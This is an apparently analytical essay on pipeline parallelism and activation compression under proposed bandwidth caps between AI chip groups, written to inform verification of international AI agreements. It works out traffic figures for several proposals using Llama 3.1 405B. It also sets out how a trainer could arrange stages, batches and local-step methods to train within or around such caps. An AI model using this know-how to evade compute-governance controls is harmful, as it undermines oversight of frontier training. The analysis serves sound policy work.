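# Pipeline parallelism and activation compression under bandwidth caps between groups of AI chips

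## Bandwidth caps between chip groups, and how training is divided among chips

Pipeline parallelism is a way to train a large neural network on many chips at once. Each set of chips holds consecutive layers, processes the data it receives and passes the results to the set that holds the next layers. Activation compression shrinks those results before the chips send them. Engineers use the two techniques to train models that do not fit on one machine, and to train over connections slower than those in a purpose-built data centre.

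The techniques also matter for arms control. Several proposals for verifying an international agreement on AI would let chips communicate quickly within a small group but only slowly between groups. Companies could still run existing models for their users, but training a large new model would take impractically long. Whether such a limit works depends on how much data a training run must send between groups to make progress, and better methods keep reducing that amount.

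A *group* (also called a pod, node or fixed set) is a set of chips connected to each other by fast, uncapped links. A *cap* is the highest data rate that an agreement allows, either on one link between two groups or on all of one group's outside links combined.

### Why serving needs so little traffic

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token can be identified with about two bytes. Running a trained model for users (inference, or serving) may take dozens of chips that exchange a lot of data, but if those chips are all in one group, only text has to enter and leave the group. Two copies of the model in different groups exchange no data.

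In training, the copies have to stay identical, so every group must share the changes it has computed for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the changes come to 1.34 terabytes per training step. If a step takes ten seconds, a group must send about 134 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive as much. A group of 72 chips that serves the same model, at a generous 10,000 tokens per second per chip, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s). Training in this example needs nearly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as serving, and the case for caps depends on that difference.

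That ratio holds for the most wasteful way to train, which a trainer under a cap would not choose. Serving can also require large transfers, because a model's weights must be loaded onto a group before the group can serve it. Loading 6 terabytes of weights takes more than 13 hours at 125 MB/s and about ten weeks at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting rare bursts, or passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts. They also note that the contrast between training and serving applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text and every weight changes. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference with a little weight adjustment, and LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it has far less data to share. They leave open whether a cap would hinder either method.

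### From the Fixed Set to the proposed values

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to the "Fixed Set" that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described in a January 2024 working paper for RAND, an American research institute. The core idea had appeared a few months earlier. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, was looking for a way to exempt some advanced chips from those controls. In a question for public comment in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS suggested a product of up to, for example, 256 AI chips that communicate freely among themselves but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside, "in at least one of the input or output direction". Restricting one direction is enough in principle, since a group that takes part in a larger training run has to both send and receive. BIS's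 stated aim was to prevent the training of large models with dangerous capabilities while still allowing small and medium training.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Fixed Set, in which the maker assembles chips into a pod and authorises each one to form fast connections only with the others. A root of trust, a protected component that holds cryptographic keys, checks that nobody has added a chip or altered the firmware. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a drawback of this design is that they could not be replaced with spares. The paper also describes an alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth, which a regulator could raise or lower.

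Later in 2024 Scher and Thiergart applied the idea to treaty verification rather than export control. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, they made the theoretical case that a bandwidth limit could block training while allowing inference, and suggested tentative values. Network equipment or software can impose such a limit on chips that companies already own, so it could be introduced sooner than one that requires new chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates networking limits inside the chip as speculative and limits in the external network as near-term. Ansari also says that no one has published a quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training without stopping legitimate scientific computing. This criticism is somewhat too harsh, since Scher and Thiergart had suggested values, but nobody had tested them on hardware when Ansari wrote.

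The best-known bandwidth figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Separate machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have a total bandwidth between them of more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), about 3.1 GB/s. This threshold is used to decide what must be registered and doesn't limit bandwidth itself. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost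 any internet connection outside a data centre, so private individuals would not break the rule by accident.

In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a company that designs verification systems, proposes treating a rack of 72 Nvidia chips as one group and throttling its total traffic to 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. To set this cap, Lucid started from the busiest serving it could imagine. A rack that only reads users' text processes about 450,000 tokens per second, which at four bytes each is 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with the overhead of encryption and formatting. Requests full of images could raise that to 30 to 60 MB/s. Doubling the upper figure gives roughly the proposed cap.

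Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built their prototype under a MIRI researcher's supervision, propose much lower limits. They suggest either a monitor that raises an alert when traffic between nodes exceeds a default threshold of 1 to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), or a hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s).

| Proposal | Value | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) | All outside traffic of a set of up to, for example, 256 chips, in at least one direction |
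| Scher and colleagues | 25 Gbit/s (3.1 GB/s) | Sum of bandwidth between machines; above it they count as one cluster |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) each way | All outside traffic of a 72-chip rack, averaged over 60 seconds |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1–10 Mbit/s (0.125–1.25 MB/s), or a hard limit of 1 MB/s | Traffic between nodes, which held two chips each in the prototype |

The last two rows look a hundredfold or more apart, but much of the distance comes from the size of the group. Lucid's cap amounts to about 14 Mbit/s per chip. The prototype's threshold, spread over two chips, amounts to between 0.5 and 5. It would not carry over to a full rack unchanged: by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own estimate a 72-chip group serving DeepSeek-R1 at full tilt needs 1.4 MB/s, or about 11 Mbit/s, which is already above the top of their default range. (They do let an operator with unusual needs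 negotiate a different figure.)

It also matters whether a proposal caps each link or a group's total. If a group has ten neighbours, a cap of 1 Gbit/s per link lets it send 10 Gbit/s in all, while a cap of 1 Gbit/s in total leaves 0.1 Gbit/s for each neighbour. BIS and Lucid Computing cap the total. MIRI's treaty threshold is a sum over the entire cluster, so on a literal reading a chain of thirty machines joined by 29 links of 1 Gbit/s exceeds it, although each link is slow. The prototype is ambiguous because its protocol compares the threshold with the traffic between each pair of nodes, while its monitor counts the bytes that pass through each node. These two measures are equal with two nodes but could differ by a factor of 99 with a hundred.

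Soon after bandwidth caps were first proposed, people began to question how long any particular cap would remain effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) grants that fixed sets have some near-term value but calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable", citing work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training by two orders of magnitude. The strength of this objection depends on which kind of traffic a method reduces, and therefore on how the training work is divided among chips.

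### A training step and four ways to divide it

Training repeats one step many thousands of times, and each step has three parts. In the first, the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers in order. Each layer takes in one vector per token and passes a new one to the next layer. These vectors are the *activations*, and their length d is the model's *width*. The last layer predicts each next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were.

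The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. For every token, each layer receives an *activation gradient*, a vector the same length as the activation vector. Each entry measures how a small change in the corresponding number in the layer's output would affect the loss. The layer uses this vector to compute the activation gradient for the layer before it and its own *weight gradients*, which measure how a small change in each of its weights would affect the loss.

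In its simplest form, the update that follows replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g is the weight's gradient averaged over the batch and η is a small step size. Adam, the usual update rule for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, of g and g². It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the direction and size of the change.

**Data parallelism** exploits the fact that g is an average. Each group gets a complete copy of the model (a *replica*) and computes the average over its own share of the batch. Combining these results gives the same update, apart from rounding, as processing the whole batch on one machine. The groups exchange one number per weight once per step, however many tokens each replica has processed, so doubling the batch halves the traffic per token. Low-communication methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo reduce traffic further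 by letting each replica make many updates alone before the replicas combine. A common variant of data parallelism for fast networks splits the weights among the replicas to save memory, but every chip must then fetch the missing weights during each forward and backward pass. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's ordinary training runs used this variant, which is one of the worst for a slow link.

**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by layers. Each group holds a *stage*, a run of consecutive layers, and the *boundary* is the point between two consecutive stages in different groups. At a boundary, every token sends one activation vector forward and, later in the step, one activation gradient back. If a stage waited for the entire batch, all the other stages would sit idle, so the trainer splits the batch into *microbatches* that follow one another through the stages. Data therefore crosses each boundary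 many times in a step, once per microbatch in each direction. The volume depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, not on the number of weights in a stage, so adding layers to a stage doesn't increase traffic. A stage communicates only with its neighbours. A stage in the middle sends activations to the next group and gradients to the previous one, and these two streams share the same bandwidth if the cap applies to the group's total, but each has its own if the cap applies to each link.

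**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers among chips. Each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result, and the chips must sum these results before the next operation can begin. In the standard arrangement for a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If a 100-layer model were split this way between two groups, each token would require 400 of these exchanges, each sending a full vector in both directions. A pipeline boundary in the same place would send only one vector per token in each direction. The chips are also mostly idle while they wait for the sum. Trainers therefore avoid running tensor parallelism over slow links when they can, and keep it within a group, often within a single machine.

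**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of sub-networks (experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts. At each of these layers, every token's activation vector goes to the chips that hold its chosen experts (up to eight chips if the model uses eight experts per token), and the results go back. The backward pass sends gradients in the same way. Because the destinations change from token to token, almost any chip may need to reach any other. As with tensor parallelism, the traffic grows with the number of layers, and expert parallelism also belongs inside a group.

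Inference relies on the same techniques. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that both training and inference spread one model over dozens or low hundreds of chips that communicate heavily. A group therefore has to be large enough for the model it serves. Otherwise, activations would cross the capped links even during inference, and the difference between training and inference that justifies the cap would shrink. The fast links within a group that make it good at inference also make it good at training any model that fits inside it.

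### What fits inside one group

A bandwidth cap between groups does not limit training that stays within one group. The first limit on what a single group can train is its memory. Ordinary mixed-precision training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per parameter, a figure Lucid Computing takes from the paper on ZeRO, a technique for splitting training memory among chips. The weight takes two bytes in the 16-bit form used for computing, and its gradient takes another two. A more precise copy of the weight, which keeps tiny updates from being lost to rounding, takes four bytes, and Adam's two running averages take four bytes each. Lucid considers 8 bytes per parameter achievable with aggressive use of 8-bit numbers. Serving a model is possible with one byte per parameter, plus working space.

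Lucid's rack has 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. If none is set aside for activations, it can hold a model of about 840 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.7 trillion at 8 bytes. Moving Adam's averages to the rack's slower memory would make room for a larger model but slow training somewhat. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. MIRI has since added that memory figure to the definition as a second limit alongside computing power. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training network built from small unregistered nodes and requires five times as many nodes.

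Training time also limits what a single rack can do. Lucid assumes that a rack sustains 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in training. At that speed, one rack reaches 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which MIRI's draft prohibits training runs, in 40 days without using its capped link. A cap alone therefore does not enforce that limit, but MIRI's draft would also have inspectors monitor a rack this big. The cap does constrain frontier runs, because they need many racks that communicate with each other. Lucid's reference run of 10²⁷ operations would take 110 years on one rack, or three months on about 440 racks.

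If a model fits in one rack during training, each rack can hold a replica, and the racks exchange only weight gradients, which the trainer can send rarely. Lucid estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable has 6 trillion parameters. The weights of such a model fill 6 of a rack's 13.5 terabytes of memory, so one rack can serve it, but training it takes 96 terabytes by the usual accounting, or about seven racks. A model ten times larger would need 36 to 71 racks for one replica. Most low-communication methods, including DiLoCo, assume that each participating group can hold the whole model, so they do not apply between single racks at these sizes.

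One replica must then span several groups. Tensor and expert parallelism send too much data to connect them, which leaves pipeline parallelism, where activations and their gradients cross the capped links for every token of training data. To guard against this, Lucid Computing added a second barrier to its design, a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen rack so that one pipeline stage cannot reliably address the next. The other proposals depend on the cap alone to make communication between stages too slow.

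## How much data must cross between groups

The traffic at a pipeline boundary depends on how many tokens a stage processes per second and how many bytes must cross per token. Both follow from the dimensions of the model and the speed of the chips.

### Activation traffic at one boundary

Nearly all the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. In a dense model, where every token uses every parameter, the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because each layer needs one matrix multiplication for the activation gradient and another for its weight gradients. A stage with P parameters therefore takes 6P operations per token, and a group that sustains F useful operations per second handles F/(6P) tokens per second. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph,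 2024) uses the same count of 6 operations per parameter per token in a theoretical model of how large training runs can get.

A token's activation vector has d numbers, or q·d bytes at q bytes per number, and its activation gradient is the same size. The traffic in each direction is

q · d · F / (6P) bytes per second.

The bandwidth needed between groups rises in proportion to chip speed, because a faster stage produces more data to send per second. It falls as the number of parameters per stage increases, because each token then takes the group longer to process.

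The formula assumes that each vector crosses only once. However, when the chips in a stage use tensor parallelism, they all end up with the same output, and a naive program sends it once per chip. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes servers of eight chips that sent the same data eight times. To fix this, each chip sent an eighth of the vector, and the receiving server reassembled it over its fast internal links. Without that fix, every activation figure below would be eight times as large.

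The formula also leaves out attention scoring, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with each other. This step uses no parameters but takes time. By the Megatron-LM paper's operation count, it adds a fraction s/(6d) to the work for sequences of s tokens, or about 8 percent in the example that follows. The true traffic is therefore slightly lower than the formula gives.

### A running example: Llama 3.1 405B

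This calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, an old model by now, because Meta published the necessary details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama team, 2024) reports 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a sustained 400 trillion useful operations per second on each of 16,384 H100 chips.

Suppose a trainer splits the model into four stages and puts each in a group of 64 H100s. The layers don't divide evenly by four, but the first and last stages also hold the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. With 31 layers in each outer stage and 32 in each middle one, every stage has about 101 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter a stage takes 1.6 of the group's 5.1 terabytes of memory, while the whole model would take 6.5 and not fit. (At the leaner 8 bytes it would take 3.2, so a determined trainer might manage without a pipeline at this size.)

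A group performs 64 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2.56 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 6 × 1.01 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it processes about 42,000 tokens per second. With 16-bit numbers, each token requires sending 32,768 bytes, so each boundary needs 1.4 GB/s, or 11 Gbit/s, in each direction.

A middle stage has two boundaries, so it sends 22 Gbit/s in total and receives the same amount. A cap of 11 Gbit/s on each link would therefore not slow this run, but the same cap on a group's total output would halve the run's speed. In general, if the chips keep computing while they send, the slowdown is the required rate divided by the cap.

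Lucid Computing instead averages this traffic evenly over the groups. A pipeline of S stages has S − 1 boundaries, so each token makes 2(S − 1) crossings in total. In Lucid's own example, with 36 stages, the average is very close to the 2 vectors per token that a middle group sends, but with four stages it is only 1.5. The middle group's traffic is the figure to use, because the whole pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage.

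This traffic is negligible in an ordinary cluster. Meta used 16 stages of eight chips each, for which the formula gives 5.5 Gbit/s per boundary, and each chip had a 400 Gbit/s network connection. Meta even had enough bandwidth to use an interleaved schedule, which assigns each server several separate runs of layers and passes every microbatch through the servers several times. Interleaving reduces idle time but multiplies the traffic by the number of passes, which makes it a poor choice under a bandwidth cap.

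### The square-cube law

In a standard transformer layer, attention uses four matrices of size d × d, and the feed-forward part uses two of size d × 4d. Together they have 12d² parameters. Llama's matrices have other shapes, but its published dimensions work out to 11.9d² per layer. A stage of L layers therefore has about 12Ld² parameters, and the traffic in each direction becomes

q · F / (72 · L · d) bytes per second.

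With the same number of layers per stage and the same computing speed, doubling the width halves the traffic.

In *SWARM Parallelism*, a 2023 paper presenting a system for training over slow and unreliable connections, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after the principle in physics. They start from a simplified pipeline in which each stage is an n × n matrix and the data passing through it is another. Multiplying the two takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result to be sent has only n² numbers. If n doubles, the stage has eight times as much to compute and four times as much to send. In a real transformer, the feed-forward work per token grows with d² and the vector with d, so the ratio of computation to data sent changes in the same way. Longer sequences also help a little, because they add attention scoring without enlarging the vector.

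To test this, Ryabinin and colleagues put one layer on each of 12 single-chip servers with 500 Mbit/s connections. The chips were busy 32 percent of the time at a width of 4,096 and 82 percent at 12,288. Tripling the width should cut the traffic per operation to a third, which could have raised the busy time from 32 percent to at most 96 percent, so the measurement supports the law without matching it exactly.

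Larger models can use slower links only if the groups also get more memory. In that experiment, a server held one layer whatever its width, so the wider model also had nine times as many parameters per server. Groups under a cap have a fixed amount of memory. Once a stage fills it, P cannot grow, so a wider model has fewer layers in each stage and q·d·F/(6P) increases with d. If Llama were twice as wide and each group still held 101 billion parameters, a stage would have about eight layers and each boundary would need 22 Gbit/s instead of 11. This is a reason for an agreement to limit both memory and bandwidth.

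Newer chips also need more bandwidth if their speed has grown more than their memory. The H100s in the example perform 5,000 useful operations per second for each byte of memory. Lucid assumes about 21,000 for its newer rack, partly because it expects the rack to use faster 8-bit arithmetic. If the width is the same and the stages fill the available memory, the newer group would need about four times the bandwidth to stay busy.

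### Weight gradients between replicas

One pipeline of 256 chips would need almost twelve years to process the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used. Sixteen replicas, 4,096 chips in all, would need about nine months. If each replica processes 1 million tokens per step, for a total equal to Meta's batch of 16 million, the computation takes 24 seconds per step. The 16 groups that hold the same stage then have to average their weight gradients.

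Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show the minimum traffic needed to sum gradients across replicas. To add up one number held by R replicas, at least R − 1 messages must be sent before any replica has the complete sum, and R − 1 more are needed to give it to the others. The average is therefore 2(R − 1)/R messages per replica for each parameter, which approaches 2 as R grows. A ring of groups, each holding one replica, achieves this minimum. Each group divides its gradients into R parts and sends one part at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After R − 1 rounds, each part has been fully summed in one of the groups, and another R − 1 rounds distribute the finished parts to the rest.

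With 16 replicas of a 101-billion-parameter stage and 2 bytes per number, each group sends 2 × 15/16 × 202 GB, or about 380 GB per step. Spread over 24 seconds, that is 16 GB/s, or roughly 130 Gbit/s.

If each replica processes B tokens between exchanges, the step takes 6PB/F seconds, and the average rate is

2 · q · (R − 1)/R · F / (6B) bytes per second.

The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger stage has more gradients to send but takes proportionally longer to compute them. Austin, Douglas and colleagues reach the same result in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of their online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). The remaining factors are the number of tokens between exchanges, the precision, the speed of the chips and, to a small extent, R.

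In practice 130 Gbit/s would not be quite enough. Meta summed its gradients as 32-bit numbers to keep training stable, which would raise the requirement to about 190 Gbit/s if the updated weights are still sent as 16-bit numbers. The gradients are also incomplete until the last microbatch finishes. If the groups start the exchange only then, and compute nothing until it ends, a 130 Gbit/s connection doubles the length of the step.

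A cap on each link is easier to meet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study of training across distant data centres, assumes a ring that sends data in both directions at once. Each group then sends half its data to each of two neighbours, which in this example requires about 64 Gbit/s per link.

### Which flow is larger

With an exchange at every step, the weight gradients need almost 12 times as much bandwidth as one boundary's activations. This ratio is 2P(R − 1)/(RdB), so the two flows would be equal if each replica processed 11.6 million tokens between exchanges. Bigger batches could achieve this, but 16 replicas would then have a combined batch of about 186 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million, according to Epoch AI. Beyond some size, larger batches improve the model less per token.

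The alternative is DiLoCo's method of local steps, in which the replicas combine their accumulated changes only once every H updates. Each exchange is as large as an exchange of gradients. With H = 100 and 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the average data rate falls by a factor of 400 to 0.32 Gbit/s, with each group sending 95 GB about every 40 minutes.

| Flow in the running example | Amount sent | Average rate out of the group |
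|---|---|---|
| Activations or their gradients, one boundary | 32,768 bytes per token | 11 Gbit/s |
| Both boundaries of a middle stage | 65,536 bytes per token | 22 Gbit/s |
| Weight gradients, every step, 16-bit | 380 GB per 24 seconds | about 130 Gbit/s |
| Weight changes, every 100 steps, 4-bit | 95 GB per 40 minutes | 0.32 Gbit/s |

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports a similar drop in a simulation of the same model, where each site held a whole copy of the model rather than one stage. The bandwidth at which communication takes as long as computation fell from 126.5 Gbit/s with ordinary data parallelism to 2.0 Gbit/s with 100 local steps. The simulation did not reduce the precision of the numbers.

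Local steps thus reverse the comparison, and a middle stage now sends about 70 times as much activation data as weight data. If Lucid's cap of 1 Gbit/s applied to these groups, the weight changes would fit well under it, but the activations would need 22 times the allowed bandwidth. The objection that distributed training has already cut its bandwidth needs by two orders of magnitude therefore holds only for traffic between replicas.

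The balance also depends on how many layers each stage has. The largest run in the Megatron-LM paper split a trillion-parameter model into 64 stages of only two layers each, with six replicas and about 1 million tokens per replica per step. By the formulas above, the weight gradients and the activations at one boundary were about equal in size even without local steps, and the interleaved schedule increased the activation traffic. The paper's measurements of 12.9 TB/s for the gradient exchange and 892 GB/s for the pipeline must be speeds reached during transfers, so they are consistent with this estimate. Over a whole step of about 100 seconds, 12.9 TB/s would carry far more data than the replicas had to exchange.

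A trainer under a cap would therefore want as few stages as memory allows. Llama in two stages would take 3.2 terabytes per group at 16 bytes per parameter, which still fits in 64 H100s. Each stage would process half as many tokens per second and have one boundary instead of two, so the most any group sends would fall from 22 to 5.5 Gbit/s. If the number of chips and the total batch stay the same, there are twice as many replicas with half as many tokens each, and the weight traffic doubles. With local steps, it rises only from 0.32 to about 0.66 Gbit/s. The four-stage layout is therefore moderately wasteful for this model, but it is the more useful example because models too large for two groups will have middle stages.

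### Why mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth

In a mixture-of-experts model, the P that determines computing time is the number of *active* parameters, those that one token uses. A stage processes tokens faster but still sends d numbers across the boundary for each one. The group has to store all the experts in its layers, so its memory limits the total number of parameters. For groups with full memory, the bandwidth requirement therefore rises with the ratio of total to active parameters.

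Lucid's hypothetical model has 60 trillion parameters and a width of 16,384, and spans 36 racks. Lucid puts the cost at 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per token, which corresponds to 4 trillion active parameters, or 111 billion per stage. A rack that sustains 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second then handles 432,000 tokens per second, and each boundary needs 14 GB/s, or 113 Gbit/s. In a dense model of the same size and width every token would take 15 times as long, and 7.5 Gbit/s would be enough. (The real difference would be smaller, since nobody would build a dense model of 60 trillion parameters that narrow.)

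Placing the experts of each layer in different groups would send more data between groups than pipeline parallelism does. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a model with 126 layers, each with its experts spread over four groups, sends about 31 times as much data between groups as a four-stage pipeline, even if each token uses only one expert per layer.

Weight traffic grows too, because the tokens in a batch together use all the experts, so the replicas have to exchange changes for every parameter. The model in Epoch AI's scenario has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active. Exchanging all 72 trillion gradients in about a fifth of a second requires 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 18 times what the active parameters alone would need. The proportion is similar in DeepSeek-V3, for which *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) counts 35 billion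 active parameters out of 671 billion. In the simulation with 100 local steps, DeepSeek-V3 needed 4.3 Gbit/s and Llama needed 2.0. The gap is smaller than the proportion of active parameters suggests because the simulation gave the two models steps of similar length, 20 and 26 seconds, rather than equal computing power.

A trainer could reduce the traffic by going back to dense models. The cap would still be a burden, because developers use experts to save computation and the trainer would lose that saving.

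### Measuring what a cap costs

Methods that reduce traffic often change what the model learns from each token. Compression adds errors to the activations, replicas drift apart during local steps, and very large batches waste data. A run can therefore process tokens at full speed and still fall behind. *Recovery*, the share of uncapped performance that survives, has to include both effects:

recovery = (tokens per second with the cap ÷ without it) × (tokens needed without the cap ÷ with it),

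where the tokens needed are those that it takes to reach the same loss. A run that keeps 80 percent of its speed but needs 25 percent more tokens has a recovery of 0.8 ÷ 1.25, or 64 percent. Lucid's "inefficiency multiple" compares chip-hours for the same model and the same number of tokens, so it covers only the first factor.

A larger batch reduces weight-gradient traffic per token, but it also reduces the training progress made per token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a conjecture by McCandlish and colleagues that the progress made in one step is proportional to 1/(1 + n/b), where b is the batch size and n is a "noise scale" that depends on how well the model already predicts. Progress per token is then proportional to 1/(b + n). Raising the batch size from n/4 to n cuts weight-gradient traffic per token to a quarter and progress per token to 62.5 percent of their previous values.

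The second factor is easy to underestimate, because large differences in computation produce small differences in loss. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* compares models of 10 billion parameters trained on equal numbers of tokens. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.090, and four replicas that combined every 30 steps reached 2.096, which is 0.29 percent worse. In the paper's fitted law, loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.0953 when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters. Closing the 0.29 percent gap therefore takes a model about 3 percent larger trained on 3 percent more tokens, or roughly 6 percent more computation. By this measure the second factor is about 94 percent.

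The result also depends on the baseline. The same paper reports a loss of 2.086 for the method with a single replica, which is lower than the loss from ordinary data parallelism. Some of the method's benefit evidently comes from a better update rule, which someone training without a bandwidth cap could also use. With the single-replica run as the baseline, the loss with four replicas is 0.48 percent higher, and the second factor drops to about 90 percent.

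## Placing pipeline stages in separate groups

The bandwidth figures so far assume that chips always have something to compute while data crosses a link. Whether they do depends on the schedule, meaning the order in which each stage runs the forward and backward passes of its microbatches.

### One batch through four groups

The running example spreads Llama 3.1 405B over four groups of 64 H100s, and each replica processes about 1 million tokens per step. If those tokens moved through the pipeline as one block, only one group would be working at a time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that with S stages, each would be idle for a fraction 1 − 1/S of the step. With four stages, that is 75 percent.

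Suppose instead that the trainer splits the batch into 32 microbatches of about 31,000 tokens, nearly four of Llama's 8,192-token sequences. The first group runs the first microbatch through its layers in about 0.25 seconds, sends 1 GB of activations to the second group and starts on the next microbatch. The other groups do the same in turn. The last group computes the loss and begins the backward pass, which takes each group about 0.5 seconds per microbatch. The activation gradients, also 1 GB per microbatch, pass from group to group in reverse order, and each group adds its weight gradients to a running sum. Once the first group finishes the backward pass for the last microbatch, every group updates its weights and the next batch begins.

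*GPipe* (2018), the paper that popularised microbatches, applies the update in this way, once at the end. All the microbatches therefore meet the same weights, and the model learns what it would have learned on one machine, apart from rounding. A pipeline like this costs only speed. (Schedules that keep computing with slightly old weights avoid much of the waiting but lose this guarantee.)

To find the idle time, let t be the time a stage needs for both passes of one microbatch. The last stage has to wait for S − 1 forward passes before its first microbatch arrives. After its final backward pass, the gradients still have to go through S − 1 more backward passes to reach the first stage. Together these waits add (S − 1)t to the step. Each stage works for Mt, where M is the number of microbatches, so its idle share is

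(S − 1) / (M + S − 1).

With four stages and 32 microbatches, the chips are idle for 3/35 of the total time, or 8.6 percent. *GLM-130B* (2022), a report on training a 130-billion-parameter model, derives the same formula and gets 3.8 percent for 8 stages and 176 microbatches. Some papers, including *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives 9.4 percent for the running example.

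Under the formula, more microbatches mean less idle time, but each replica has a limited number of tokens to split. If the trainer used 128 replicas instead of 16 and kept Meta's total batch of 16 million tokens, each replica would get about 15 sequences per step. With one sequence per microbatch, each stage of a four-stage pipeline would be idle 17 percent of the time.

Memory is the other limit, because a stage must keep the intermediate results of each forward pass until the matching backward pass. In *GeoTrain*, a system that plans training runs across distant sites, Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026) count about ten vectors of length d per token for every layer. At 16 bits per number, a 32-layer stage stores about 330 GB per microbatch. GPipe runs all forward passes before any backward pass, so it would have to store results for 32 microbatches, or 10.5 TB. Each group in the running example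 has 3.5 TB left after storing the model's weights, gradients and optimizer averages.

The *one-forward-one-backward* schedule (1F1B) solves this problem. Once the pipeline is full, each stage alternates between a forward pass for a new microbatch and a backward pass for an old one. No stage has more than S microbatches in progress. Here S is four, so each stage stores at most 1.3 terabytes. The idle share stays the same. A trainer can save more memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. By the same count, this cuts storage to about a tenth, but repeating the forward pass adds a third to the computation.

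Newer schedules reduce the idle time itself. Interleaving does so at the price of more traffic. Zero-bubble schedules split the backward pass in two. A stage computes the activation gradient immediately, because the previous stage is waiting for it, and leaves the weight gradients for moments when it would otherwise be idle. These schedules are not yet universal. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a current training system that still uses interleaved 1F1B, because its compiled code computes both kinds of gradient in one pass. (DeepSeek's DualPipe, which feeds microbatches in from both ends, would have needed twice the parameter storage.)

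### What a slow link adds

A transfer's duration is the link's latency, which depends mostly on distance, plus the time to send the data. In *CrossPipe*, a study of pipelines that span data centres, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) put latency at no more than 10 microseconds within a campus and 30 to 100 milliseconds between distant cloud regions. Latency would therefore be negligible between groups in one building. A bandwidth cap lengthens the sending time. At 11 Gbit/s, the rate that each boundary in the running example needs, sending 1 GB takes about 0.75 seconds, the same time a group needs for both passes of a microbatch.

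Plain 1F1B performs poorly here because the first group has at most four microbatches in progress and starts a new one only when an old one has come back. Each microbatch needs four forward and four backward passes, which take 3 seconds in total, and six transfers, which take another 4.5. The pipeline therefore completes four microbatches every 7.5 seconds, or one every 1.9 seconds instead of every 0.75. The run is 2.5 times slower even though the link is fast enough to carry all the data.

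Chen and colleagues measured the effect on 32 Nvidia chips. They built a model from 62 layers of the size used in Llama 3 70B, divided it between two emulated sites and added artificial delays. When each transfer took 0.086 seconds, the time per microbatch under 1F1B rose from 0.151 to 0.241 seconds, so nearly every microbatch was delayed by a full transfer. 1F1B fixes the order of work in advance, which makes a stage wait for a late gradient even when it has another microbatch ready.

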